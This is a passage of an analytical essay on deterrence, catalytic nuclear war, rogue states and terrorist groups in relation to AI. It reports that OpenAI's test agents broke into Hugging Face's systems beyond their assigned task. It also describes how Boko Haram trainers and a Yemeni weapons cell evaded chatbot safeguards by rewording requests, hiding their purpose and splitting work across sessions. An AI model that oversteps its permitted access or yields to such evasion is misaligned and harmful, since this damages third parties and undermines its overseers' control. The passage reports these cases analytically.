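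Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that it has become more plausible for a third party to trigger a nuclear war between other states, partly because the third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon. It could instead tamper with the information that nuclear powers rely on. A shorter version of the argument, the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, describes several invented scenarios. In one, a group carries out a cyber operation against two rival states and makes each blame the other. One of them, expecting an attack, strikes first, and the other sees this as unprovoked aggression. In another, a third party floods social media with fake satellite images of a state's mobile missile launchers on the move.

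Johnson thinks AI adds to this danger by making convincing fakes cheaper to produce and letting less skilled groups carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Military systems that use AI may also give commanders more data than they can check and less time to check it, and operators may trust the software too much. In a crisis, leaders are already inclined to believe the worst of a rival. Zatsepina (2026) makes a related argument about Russia, though her concern is that AI's speed and opacity could lead nuclear powers to misread each other even if no third party is involved.

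The real events that resemble catalytic war are much less dramatic. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The dispute ended after the Israeli defence ministry said that the report was fictitious.

Baliga and colleagues also describe an earlier, more worrying case. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, hackers broke into American military computer networks, apparently from Abu Dhabi. In an investigation called Solar Sunrise, the Department of Defense at first blamed Iraq, and the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The case shows that a few amateurs could mislead a superpower at a dangerous moment, although the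 teenagers weren't trying to start a war and the United States did not go to war over the break-in.

Most attempts at a catalytic war would presumably fail. For one to succeed, the victim has to blame the wrong state and retaliate before it discovers the mistake, and the innocent state has to fight back. If each of these three steps had a 20 per cent chance of following from the last, an attempt would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. But the overall risk grows with the number of attempts. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, would have a 63 per cent chance of starting at least one war.

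Attackers also have reason to frame great powers. In Baliga and colleagues' model, an attacker that wants to disguise itself does best to imitate an aggressive rival whose attacks are easy to identify, because the defender will readily believe evidence against that rival. They think this helps to explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for cyberattacks that appear to come from China. Such caution makes a catalytic war (one that a third party provokes between two others) less likely, but it also makes it safer for China to attack.

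The model does not resolve this dilemma, because it ends when the defender retaliates. Baliga and colleagues find that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal always strengthens deterrence, but in a catalytic war most of the harm comes from the response of the wrongly accused state. They suggest that misattribution might sometimes stop a conflict from spreading, since a state that cannot tell who hit it may not hit back. This might apply to a covert cyberattack, but it would not apply to a missile strike or to any retaliation that a government announced to deter others.

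### How often investigators trace terrorist attacks

Lieber and Press are much more optimistic about attribution. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), they consider whether a government could pass a nuclear weapon to a terrorist group and escape blame. They reviewed a decade of terrorist incidents and found that investigators identified those responsible for 97 per cent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major American ally. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, International Security's policy brief on the study, gives a rate of 73 per cent for high-casualty attacks in general.

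Lieber and Press argue that once a terrorist group was identified as responsible for a nuclear attack, it would be easy to trace the group to its sponsor, because few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have more than one sponsor. By their count, the only sponsor with nuclear weapons, or enough material to make them, was Pakistan. They conclude that leaders who understand this will be as reluctant to give a nuclear weapon to terrorists as to use one themselves.

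The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* reports a hypothetical from Lieber and Press in which Hezbollah has bombed Israel with weapons that Israel suspects Iran of supplying. Lieber and Press find it hard to believe that Israel's leaders would hold back because they were not certain Iran was the sponsor. This is probably right, and it should help to deter Iran. However, someone trying to start a catalytic war would want a government to retaliate on suspicion.

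The study also covers only deliberate transfers, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) pointed out. If a group stole a weapon, there might be no sponsor to punish.

Some of this probably carries over to cyberattacks. One plausible reason for the difference between 73 and 97 per cent is that the United States and its main allies have good intelligence services and spend a lot on finding people who kill their citizens. They would make the same effort after a cyberattack that killed hundreds.

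Lieber and Press could narrow the possible sponsors of a nuclear attack to one country, which makes attribution much easier, as the earlier formula shows. A serious cyberattack has more possible suspects, and there will be more still if AI lets less skilled groups carry one out. Hackers also do not have to get themselves or their weapons to the target, as bombers and gunmen do, and can work from another continent through other people's computers.

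A state that wants to punish an attack can wait months for its investigators to identify the attacker, and potential attackers may be deterred if they expect to be found eventually. But a state in a nuclear crisis may have to decide how to respond within hours. A high rate of attribution is therefore better evidence that punishment can deter attacks than that a catalytic war is unlikely.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

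In July 2026 a group of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by running programs) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For about a week after the attack ended, neither Hugging Face nor the company whose agents had carried it out knew who was behind it.

According to the timeline in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), AI agents from the company's internal cybersecurity tests compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, also dates the start of the attack to 11 July and puts the number of agents involved at about 700.

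On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The company had reconstructed much of what the attacker did and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not name a suspect. It did not know which model the attacker used, or whether this was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any.

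OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, which it did not yet have reason to connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

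METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation, so this account of the attribution is largely OpenAI's own. It is also a single case, and attribution was unusually easy in some respects. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, had no wish to hide them once it understood what had happened, and could compare its findings with the victim's. A hostile government or criminal group would not have helped in this way. However, Hugging Face already had the name of OpenAI's server, and might eventually have identified the company without its help.

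Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as an unintended result of their attempts to solve the tests, so a threat of retaliation could at most have made the company more careful beforehand. A rule that kept powerful AI away from terrorist groups and small pariah states would also have left OpenAI free to run the same tests.

If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese government laboratory during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might have traced them to an American company within days and reasonably assumed that Washington had ordered the attack. Governments can try to prevent such misunderstandings by talking, but until 20 July an honest denial from OpenAI would have been false.

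## States once called undeterrable: China in 1964 and North Korea since 2006

Two past cases provide some test of Hendrycks and colleagues' distrust of small pariah states. China tested its first nuclear device in October 1964, and North Korea tested its first in October 2006. Before each test, influential Americans doubted that ordinary deterrence would restrain that government, but neither has used a nuclear weapon since.

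### What Washington feared from a Chinese bomb

According to one of his advisers, President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified records to reconstruct what he and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, considered doing about it. Mao Zedong had talked lightly of nuclear war, and in 1963 the columnist Stewart Alsop, who had access to Kennedy's circle, wrote of Mao's "madness". CIA analysts had warned in 1961 that more nuclear states would increase the chance of "irrational and desperate action". Officials also expected India, and perhaps Japan, to want bombs of their own.

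In January 1963, three months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and several of his advisers thought the Soviet leadership much more responsible than the Chinese, and hoped for Soviet help against China. In *Blasts from the Past*, Gavin calls the threat from China in 1964 "far more terrifying" than any from Saddam Hussein's Iraq or the other regimes that the George W. Bush administration called rogue.

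### Why the United States did not attack

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to coerce China. The mildest were diplomacy and propaganda. Others included sabotage by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, a naval blockade, air attacks on nuclear sites, and a tactical nuclear strike on a single target. Kennedy was drawn to a quieter option, and one official recalled him thinking aloud about an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but wondered whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. These options look much like the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe for AI projects.

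Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the first careful analysis of what a Chinese bomb would change, and concluded that it would change very little. He reasoned that because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach America, China's leaders would be "exceedingly unlikely" to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack. Even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry", according to a passage quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). Johnson believed that China wanted the bomb to deter an attack on its territory. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, says officials in Washington understood this motive well.

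In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on whether to attack China's nuclear facilities. Destroying them would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb. But he thought the United States might not know where all the facilities were, and that an attack would set China back perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. He concluded that the threat did not justify an attack that would do such political damage or carry such military risks.

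George Rathjens, an arms control official, thought Johnson was too relaxed. He argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would devastate the United States far more than a similar loss would devastate China. This is a fair objection, because the greater American strength Johnson relied on matters only if the United States would use it. A president who expected to lose Los Angeles might hesitate to defend Taiwan, much as Schelling's French acquaintances expected Americans to hesitate over France.

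The intelligence was also worse than Washington realised. CIA analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as every other country's had, and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb actually used uranium enriched at Lanzhou. American officials had judged that plant too small because it had room for about 1,800 compressor stages and they believed 4,000 were necessary. A raid on Baotou alone would have left Lanzhou untouched. The analysts also misjudged the timing. In August 1964 they did not expect a test before the end of the year. On 15 October the agency's scientists predicted one within six to eight months, and China tested its bomb the next day. Arnold worries that spies will miss improvements in AI algorithms, which nobody can photograph, but in 1964 they misread even large industrial buildings that they had been photographing for years.

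Washington also failed to find a partner. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told Kennedy's envoy that having the bomb would make China "more restrained", because countries without one shouted the loudest. The Soviet ambassador turned down another approach in September 1964. By then President Johnson had agreed with his advisers that letting the test happen was better than making an unprovoked attack alone. An election weeks away and the growing war in Vietnam gave him other reasons to avoid a fight with China, and the records do not show which reason mattered most.

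### China with the bomb

On the day of the test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a pledge it still officially maintains. Burr and Richelson conclude that the CIA and State Department officials who expected a nuclear China to be cautious were far more accurate than Kennedy. They add that an attack would undoubtedly have done more harm than good.

In 1965 the US Navy predicted that China would have missile submarines within a few years, and suggested that it might attack the United States in a way that made the Soviet Union look guilty. Johnson (2021) fears that AI could cause this kind of war, known as catalytic war. Navy Secretary Paul Nitze and other navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

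China was not always cautious, however. In 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory as a test. In March 1969 its troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol, and that August, while the two armies were still skirmishing, Moscow threatened China's nuclear sites. In 1979 China invaded Vietnam, where it lost thousands of soldiers but did not use a nuclear weapon.

It is also hard to say how much of China's restraint came from the bomb. Robert Johnson already considered China's military policy prudent in 1963, the year before its first nuclear test, and he based his forecast on that policy. The case is therefore good evidence that the bomb did not make Mao reckless, but weaker evidence that it made him careful.

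### How "rogue state" became a category

"Rogue state" was not yet a common term in 1964. President Reagan spoke of "outlaw states" in 1985, run by "misfits, loony tunes, and squalid criminals". In early 1990, as the Cold War was ending, Pentagon officials began to warn of well-armed, hostile countries in the Third World. MERIP's *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (1998) quotes Carl Vuono, the army's chief of staff, giving this warning that April, a few months before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

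Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, then turned the idea into a policy. In September 1993 he applied a new term, "backlash states", to Iraq and Iran, according to MEES's *US Categorizes Iraq And Iran As "Backlash States"* (1993). In *Confronting Backlash States*, Lake (1994) called on the United States to contain and eventually transform five such "rogue regimes", namely Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya.

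According to American Foreign Relations' *Post–cold War Policy*, an encyclopedia article, a state was supposed to earn the label by pursuing weapons of mass destruction, supporting terrorism, severely abusing its own citizens and stridently criticising the United States. None of these criteria has much to do with whether a threat of retaliation would work, and the list did not follow them consistently. Cuba was on it because of the influence of Cuban Americans, while Syria stayed off because Washington wanted its help in the Arab–Israeli peace talks.

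The Clinton administration replaced "rogue states" with "states of concern" in June 2000, partly because North Korea, Libya and Iran had met some American demands and complained that they were still called rogue states. The change did not last. The White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, a chapter of the 2002 security strategy, says that threats of retaliation are less likely to work against rogue leaders than against the "generally status quo, risk-averse adversary" of the Cold War. Kennedy had said something similar about a Cold War adversary.

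Critics object that the label "rogue state" describes a state's relations with Washington. Litwak, in *Rogue States and U.S. Foreign Policy*, finds that the United States applied the label selectively, that its main allies rejected the policy, and that the label made it harder to change course when circumstances changed. A writer in The American Conservative complains that states aligned with the United States never get the label, however badly they violate international law. *Rogue Rage*, a review of Litwak's book in the Washington Examiner, replies that the regimes given the label earned it through repression at home and their conduct abroad, and that it should apply to more regimes.

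The reviewer may well be right about the regimes' conduct, but a brutal government can still want to survive. Saddam Hussein used chemical weapons against Iran and against Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. In 1991 he fired missiles at Israel, which had nuclear weapons, but armed them only with conventional warheads. The Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that "rogue state" still has no agreed definition, but distinguishes rogue states from failed ones because they have functioning governments. This matters for deterrence because a functioning government has something to lose and can usually order its forces to hold back.

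The label may also make deterrence harder. Lake's policy aimed to transform the regimes it contained, which gave them little reason to think better behaviour would protect them. In 2005 The Foreign Service Journal quoted the analysts Ted Galen Carpenter and Charles Peña, who saw the apparent nuclear ambitions of North Korea and Iran as a "logical, perhaps even inevitable" response to American foreign policy. On this view, a government that expects to be attacked however it behaves has good reason to want nuclear weapons.

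### North Korea above and below the nuclear threshold

Origins, a history magazine, points out that Kennedy's choices over China closely resemble those later presidents faced over North Korea. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered air strikes on North Korea's nuclear facilities but decided against them for fear that the North would invade South Korea, so North Korea deterred the United States twelve years before its first nuclear test. The two governments instead agreed that North Korea would freeze its programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors that would be very hard to use for making bombs. The agreement had collapsed by 2003, and North Korea tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017.

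North Korea has threatened nuclear war many times in the past twenty years without starting one. This may be because the inequality for deterrence by punishment, p × C > G, holds. There would be little doubt about who had launched a North Korean missile, so p is high, and C is high because the retaliation would probably end the Kim family's rule.

North Korea has been much less restrained in other ways. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea denied responsibility. That November, North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. South Korea fired back, but neither attack led to a wider war. Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that smaller attacks become safer when both sides are sure that neither wants a nuclear war. Scholars call this the stability–instability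 paradox.

North Korea has also sold weapons and weapons technology. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria that American officials said North Korea had helped build. Since 2023 North Korea has supplied Russia with shells and ballistic missiles for the war in Ukraine, and in 2024 it also sent troops.

Cyber theft has become one of North Korea's main sources of foreign money. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea within days. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that North Korea stole about $2.02 billion in 2025, bringing its total to $6.75 billion.

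Identifying North Korea as the thief has evidently not been enough to stop the thefts, partly because the country is already under such heavy sanctions that there is little left to threaten it with. Suppose, using invented figures, that sanctions cost it $10 billion a year, and that its leaders see a 95 per cent chance of sanctions continuing if they keep stealing and a 90 per cent chance if they stop. Stealing then adds 0.05 × $10 billion, or $500 million, to the expected cost of sanctions. Since the thefts actually bring in about $2 billion, a perfectly rational government would keep stealing.

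North Korea already uses AI for this kind of work. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used its Claude models to get remote jobs at large American companies under false identities and then do the work. Some of them seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without help. In February 2026 Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, described an attack on a cryptocurrency company by a group it links to North Korea. The victim reported a video call with an apparent deepfake of another company's chief executive, although Mandiant could not confirm that AI had produced it. In both cases AI seems to have helped with familiar kinds of fraud. The jobs scheme may matter more, because it suggests the regime can now use people it would once have had to train for years.

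### Waltz and Sagan

The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan argued for decades about whether new nuclear states are dangerous. Waltz claimed in 1981 that the spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. He argued that leaders considering a conventional war can persuade themselves that they will win quickly or lose only a little territory. Nuclear weapons, in his view, make the possible loss so large and obvious that even a badly informed or ruthless leader will be careful. He thought a small arsenal was enough, provided an enemy could not be sure of destroying all of it.

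Sagan replied that organisations control nuclear weapons, and organisations do not always do what is best for the state. He expected military officers to be more inclined than civilians towards preventive war, and thought that routine and rivalry between services could leave weapons exposed to attack. Complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another also have accidents, and secrecy makes it harder to learn from them. New nuclear states might therefore fail to meet the conditions for deterrence even if their leaders wanted to survive as much as Waltz assumed.

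China's caution after 1964 and North Korea's failure to use its weapons fit Waltz's argument fairly well. The fighting of 1969 is a problem for him, since China attacked a much stronger nuclear power. Sagan can point to the American plans for preventive attack, which show how dangerous the period before a new arsenal is ready can be. But the people pressing for action in 1963 were mostly civilians, led by Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the April report, called the overt use of force against China "unrealistic". Sagan's theory predicts nearly the reverse, although the Joint Chiefs later proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

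China's 1966 missile test supports Sagan's argument about accidents, since a malfunction could have dropped a live warhead on a Chinese town. Outsiders know very little about North Korea's safety record. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, which could turn a false alarm into a war.

The fact that neither China nor North Korea has used a nuclear weapon is strong evidence against the idea that they would attack as soon as they could, but much weaker evidence about the risk of rare accidents. The two states have had nuclear weapons for about 82 years between them. If each had a constant 3.6 per cent chance of using one in any year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no use in all that time, even though a single state would be slightly more likely than not to use one within 20 years. According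 to the Wilson Center's *New Article by Senior Advisor Francis J. Gavin*, Gavin thinks that Waltz and Sagan should both have revised their arguments to reflect newly opened archives, and allowed for how little knowledge and time policymakers have.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

China and North Korea seem to have refrained from nuclear attack because each had a territory and a regime to lose, and because everyone would have known who fired. A government that used AI to shut down a rival's power grid for a month would also have a territory and a regime to lose, but it might expect to stay anonymous.

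North Korea's thefts are a better guide than its nuclear arsenal to how it might use advanced AI. The thefts happen one at a time, none is serious enough to justify a war, and the government can deny each of them. AI that made such operations easier would raise G, the gain from attacking, without changing the punishment. Very large attacks might remain easier to deter because the victim would have more reason to retaliate, unless many other actors had the same AI and could be blamed instead.

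The spread of AI models would be harder to stop than the spread of reactors because models can be copied. The Syrian reactor took years to build, and Israel could destroy it in one night. If North Korea obtained the weights of a model that was good at hacking, it could sell a copy on a hard drive and keep the original. An air strike could not reliably undo the sale, and years might pass before anyone noticed it.

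There is a reasonable case for keeping some AI capabilities from North Korea, based on what its government already does when it expects little extra punishment and on its history of selling what it has. This case holds even if Kim Jong Un is rational. It is weaker for a state that Washington dislikes but has no such history. American officials have also been wrong about whom to trust. In 1963 they saw the Soviet Union as the responsible power and China as the dangerous one, and China is now one of the two states whose rationality MAIM most depends on.

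## Extremist and armed groups: Aum Shinrikyo, Boko Haram and a weapons cell in Yemen

Terrorist groups are Hendrycks and colleagues' other kind of rogue actor, and their distrust of deterrence seems easier to justify in this case. A group may have no cities to lose and no government to negotiate with. But the term "terrorist group" is very broad, covering a Japanese cult that wanted the world to end and, on many governments' lists, a movement that runs Yemen's capital.

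Trager and Zagorcheva suggest sorting groups by how committed they are to their goals and how far those goals conflict with the state's. If a group wants something the state could tolerate, a bargain may restrain it, as with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front. If the goals conflict but the members are only moderately committed, threats to their lives, freedom or money may deter them. Punishment is least promising against a committed group whose goals the state could never accept.

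### Aum Shinrikyo's resources and failures

Aum Shinrikyo was a religious movement that Shoko Asahara founded in Japan in the 1980s. He preached that the world was heading for Armageddon, and in the early 1990s his inner circle began trying to make weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and its membership included several trained scientists. It also had enough money to build laboratories and buy a Russian military helicopter.

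Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) examined these programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. Much of their evidence came from the people who had run the programmes. Some of those interviewed were on death row, according to a review of the study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

Aum's biological programme failed. Its members tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax. They released the products several times in and around Tokyo, with no known deaths. The anthrax they spread in 1993 was a strain used in animal vaccines, which does not cause the disease in people.

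The chemical programme was much more effective. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against Aum, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo underground. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured.

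When he presented the study, Danzig said the two programmes differed because growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied viruses rather than bacteria. The cult's hierarchy let Asahara order and pay for a weapons programme without persuading anyone outside his circle, but Danzig and colleagues found that it also distorted the cult's judgement of how the work was going.

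The sarin attack could also have been far worse. Aum had planned to make about 70 tonnes of sarin, in a plant that never worked as intended. The sarin it used in Tokyo was a small, impure batch made in a hurry, and the crude way members released it reduced the harm further. Aum's lack of capability therefore saved many lives in Tokyo, far more than any restraint on its part did.

Aum carried on despite accidents in both its biological and chemical programmes, and when the biological work produced nothing, its leaders put more effort into chemicals. A government that denies such a group one means of mass killing has to expect it to look for another. Aum's chemical weapons were less destructive than a working biological weapon might have been, so the failure of the biological programme still mattered a great deal.

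### Could a threat have stopped Aum?

The Japanese authorities did little before 1995 to test whether Aum could be deterred, though it is often the first example of a group that nobody could deter. Asahara's goals were certainly incompatible with the Japanese state's, and his closest followers were willing to kill for him. But when members murdered a lawyer working against the cult, his wife and their baby son in 1989, the police, who were wary of investigating a registered religion, did not solve the case for almost six years. After the Matsumoto attack, they first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. Aum's leaders therefore had good reason to think that p, the chance of punishment in the deterrence condition p × C > G, was low.

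On 1 January 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that police had found traces of sarin near one of Aum's compounds. Aum's leaders responded by having their sarin stock destroyed to get rid of the evidence. This shows that they could weigh risks, whatever they believed about Armageddon.

By March they expected the police to raid the cult anyway, and they attacked the underground in the hope of disrupting the raid. The version of the condition that allows for punishment of those who refrain, (p − q) × C > G, describes their position well. Suppose they thought ruin was certain if they attacked and 95 per cent likely if they did not. With a punishment worth 100, attacking adds only 5 to its expected cost, and a gain of 10 from delaying the police would outweigh that. A more severe penalty could hardly have helped, because the leaders had already committed enough murders to be hanged.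 (Japan executed Asahara and 12 others in 2018.)

The police could not sensibly have offered murderers a pardon in return for staying quiet, but they could have investigated seriously years earlier, which might have frightened some members and exposed others. Aum depended on a lot of people to buy materials, put up buildings and work in laboratories, and many of them did not want to start Armageddon. Trager and Zagorcheva's argument about less committed supporters applies to them quite well, although Aum sometimes killed members who tried to leave, which would have given doubters a strong reason to obey.

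Aum's leaders might have been deterrable for part of the cult's history, but almost certainly were not by the end. A government could not have relied on noticing when this changed. That uncertainty is a better reason to keep mass-casualty weapons from such groups than the claim that their members are irrational.

### Boko Haram and its use of AI

Boko Haram, an Islamist movement in north-eastern Nigeria, has killed far more people than Aum, almost entirely with guns and bombs. HumAngle's *The Making of the Boko Haram Army* puts the number the group killed between 2009 and 2020 at over 35,000. The movement has split into two main factions, one of which is the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP).

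Antonia Juelich, a researcher on technology and terrorism, has made the most detailed study of how Boko Haram uses AI. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published it in July 2026. Juelich interviewed 27 former members from both factions face to face, in 57 interviews, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She had been researching Boko Haram for almost a decade, and she says this is why the former members would talk to her. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) says the group has used the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

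In Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Juelich reports that the former members told her the group had used AI since 2023 to learn to operate captured weapons, make its bombs more lethal, devise tactics, study failed attacks and avoid detection. They said AI had also played an important part in helping the group learn to arm drones. One former commander said that "trial and error can kill you", but that AI "gives you accuracy".

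ISWAP commanders asked AI how to get motorcycles across the trenches the Nigerian army had dug around its bases. A former ISWAP member quoted in Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* said the group had learned from AI-assisted analysis to attack with smaller, better-coordinated units.

According to ADF Magazine, which covers African security, former ISWAP members also described foreign trainers from Islamic State who brought laptops, encrypted internet connections and accounts, and taught members to word their questions so that the models would answer. If this is right, a rule that kept accounts from people in north-eastern Nigeria would have achieved very little, because the accounts came from outside.

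### What the interviews can establish

Former members are probably the best witnesses available, but some may exaggerate to impress a visitor or to blame an AI model for what they did, and others may play down their own part. They know what they asked the model and what the group did afterwards, but neither they nor Juelich can know what the group would have done without it.

The foreign trainers make this problem worse because they brought military experience as well as laptops. If ISWAP fought better afterwards, that experience may explain most of the improvement, even if the fighters who used the laptops credit AI. Accounts from twenty-seven people also cannot show how common AI use is in a movement with thousands of fighters. The accounts agree on the main points, so they are unlikely to be wholly invented, but the size of the effect is unknown.

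CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and says that many claims about the subject are speculative. Juelich's examples fit that prediction well, and she writes that they have not reached the level of a mass-casualty catastrophe.

A cumulative effect can still kill many people. Boko Haram's 35,000 victims over 12 years average roughly 2,900 a year. If AI made the group 10 per cent deadlier (an invented figure), about 290 more people would die every year, more than 20 times as many as died in the Tokyo attack. That is a strong reason to stop Boko Haram from using AI, but it has almost nothing to do with deterrence between great powers, because a better way to cross a trench in Borno State would not make the United States or China more dangerous to the other.

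### Bargains with Boko Haram

The Tide (2021) reports that Boko Haram wants an Islamic state in Nigeria and the wider Lake Chad basin. Nigeria could never grant that, but the group has also bargained for smaller things. In 2017 it exchanged 82 of the schoolgirls it had kidnapped from Chibok for imprisoned members. ISWAP has held territory and taxed its residents, which gives it property and a reputation to protect. It broke with Boko Haram's leader, Abubakar Shekau, partly because he killed so many Muslim civilians.

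By Trager and Zagorcheva's test, threats and offers should be able to influence some of Boko Haram's conduct, but the record of punishment is discouraging. Nigerian police killed the movement's founder, Mohammed Yusuf, in custody in 2009, and the movement became much more violent under Shekau. A fighter whose leader was shot after surrendering or being captured has little reason to believe that giving up will protect him.

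Nigeria runs programmes to return former fighters to civilian life, but the Institute for Security Studies reports that many former fighters who were dissatisfied with them have gone back to Boko Haram, taking information and contacts with them. One reason they leave is that their home communities mistrust them. The offer of civilian life that is supposed to accompany the threat of punishment is therefore weak. Improving it might restrain ordinary fighters more than harsher punishment would, but it would be much less likely to work on leaders who think they are building God's state.

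Boko Haram has also killed on a large scale despite its limited capabilities, using rifles and home-made bombs. It lacks the means to do catastrophic damage in a single attack, and nothing former members told Juelich suggests that AI had given it those means.

### The weapons cell in northern Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which AI replaced scarce experts more directly. The company found that a group in northern Yemen had used its Claude models to write software for guided weapons. The group had three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design.

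The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a different job. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all. The cell hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed the whole project.

Anthropic has no evidence that the cell produced a working weapon. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but the test seems to have failed, because within hours the cell asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic then banned the accounts and passed information to governments and other companies, but the cell had already built simulation tools that would run offline without Claude.

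This account comes from a company describing its own product, and outsiders cannot check the records behind it. Anthropic acknowledges that it saw only part of the weapons effort, but it could read the cell's actual requests, whereas Juelich had to rely on people's memories. The evidence that the cell used Claude to write weapons software is strong. It is much harder to judge how much difference Claude made, since Anthropic says that the people in these cases already had expertise in the hardware. The failed test does not settle the question, because rockets built by human engineers often fail too.

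### Was the cell Houthi?

The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, took Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and control most of the country's north-west. They have fired missiles at Israel and at ships in the Red Sea. Juelich writes that "the Houthis used Claude Code" to write guidance software for a rocket, but her article gives no evidence that the cell was theirs.

Anthropic names no group, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes only a cell in the north of Yemen. The Houthis are the obvious suspects. Few others in that area could run three missile programmes, and it is hard to imagine anyone test-firing a rocket there without the Houthis knowing. A range of 2,000 kilometres would also bring most of Israel within reach. These are reasons for suspicion, but they don't show who gave the cell its orders or whether it was a contractor,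 a military unit or a group of enthusiasts hoping to sell its work.

If the cell worked for the Houthis, it belonged to a movement with much to lose, because the Houthis collect taxes, run ministries and depend on ports. Trager and Zagorcheva would expect such a movement to respond to threats, and in 2025 it did so to some extent. The United States began a bombing campaign in March to stop attacks on Red Sea shipping, and on 6 May Oman announced that the two sides had agreed to stop attacking each other. But the Houthis kept firing at Israel, and in July they sank two merchant ships.

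Each side could claim to have deterred the other, since the Houthis stopped attacking American ships and the United States ended an expensive campaign that had not disarmed them. The truce suggests that a threat can stop such a movement from taking a specific action against a specific enemy, which is roughly how deterrence works between states too.

But a threat that stops the Houthis from firing missiles may not stop them from developing missiles. For a movement that expects more bombing, a longer-range missile is a way to deter its enemies, which is also why China and North Korea wanted nuclear weapons. So the argument for limiting capability in this case depends on whether other governments want to face Houthis who have better missiles, not on whether the Houthis are less rational than the US government.

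### Tests of what AI models will tell an attacker

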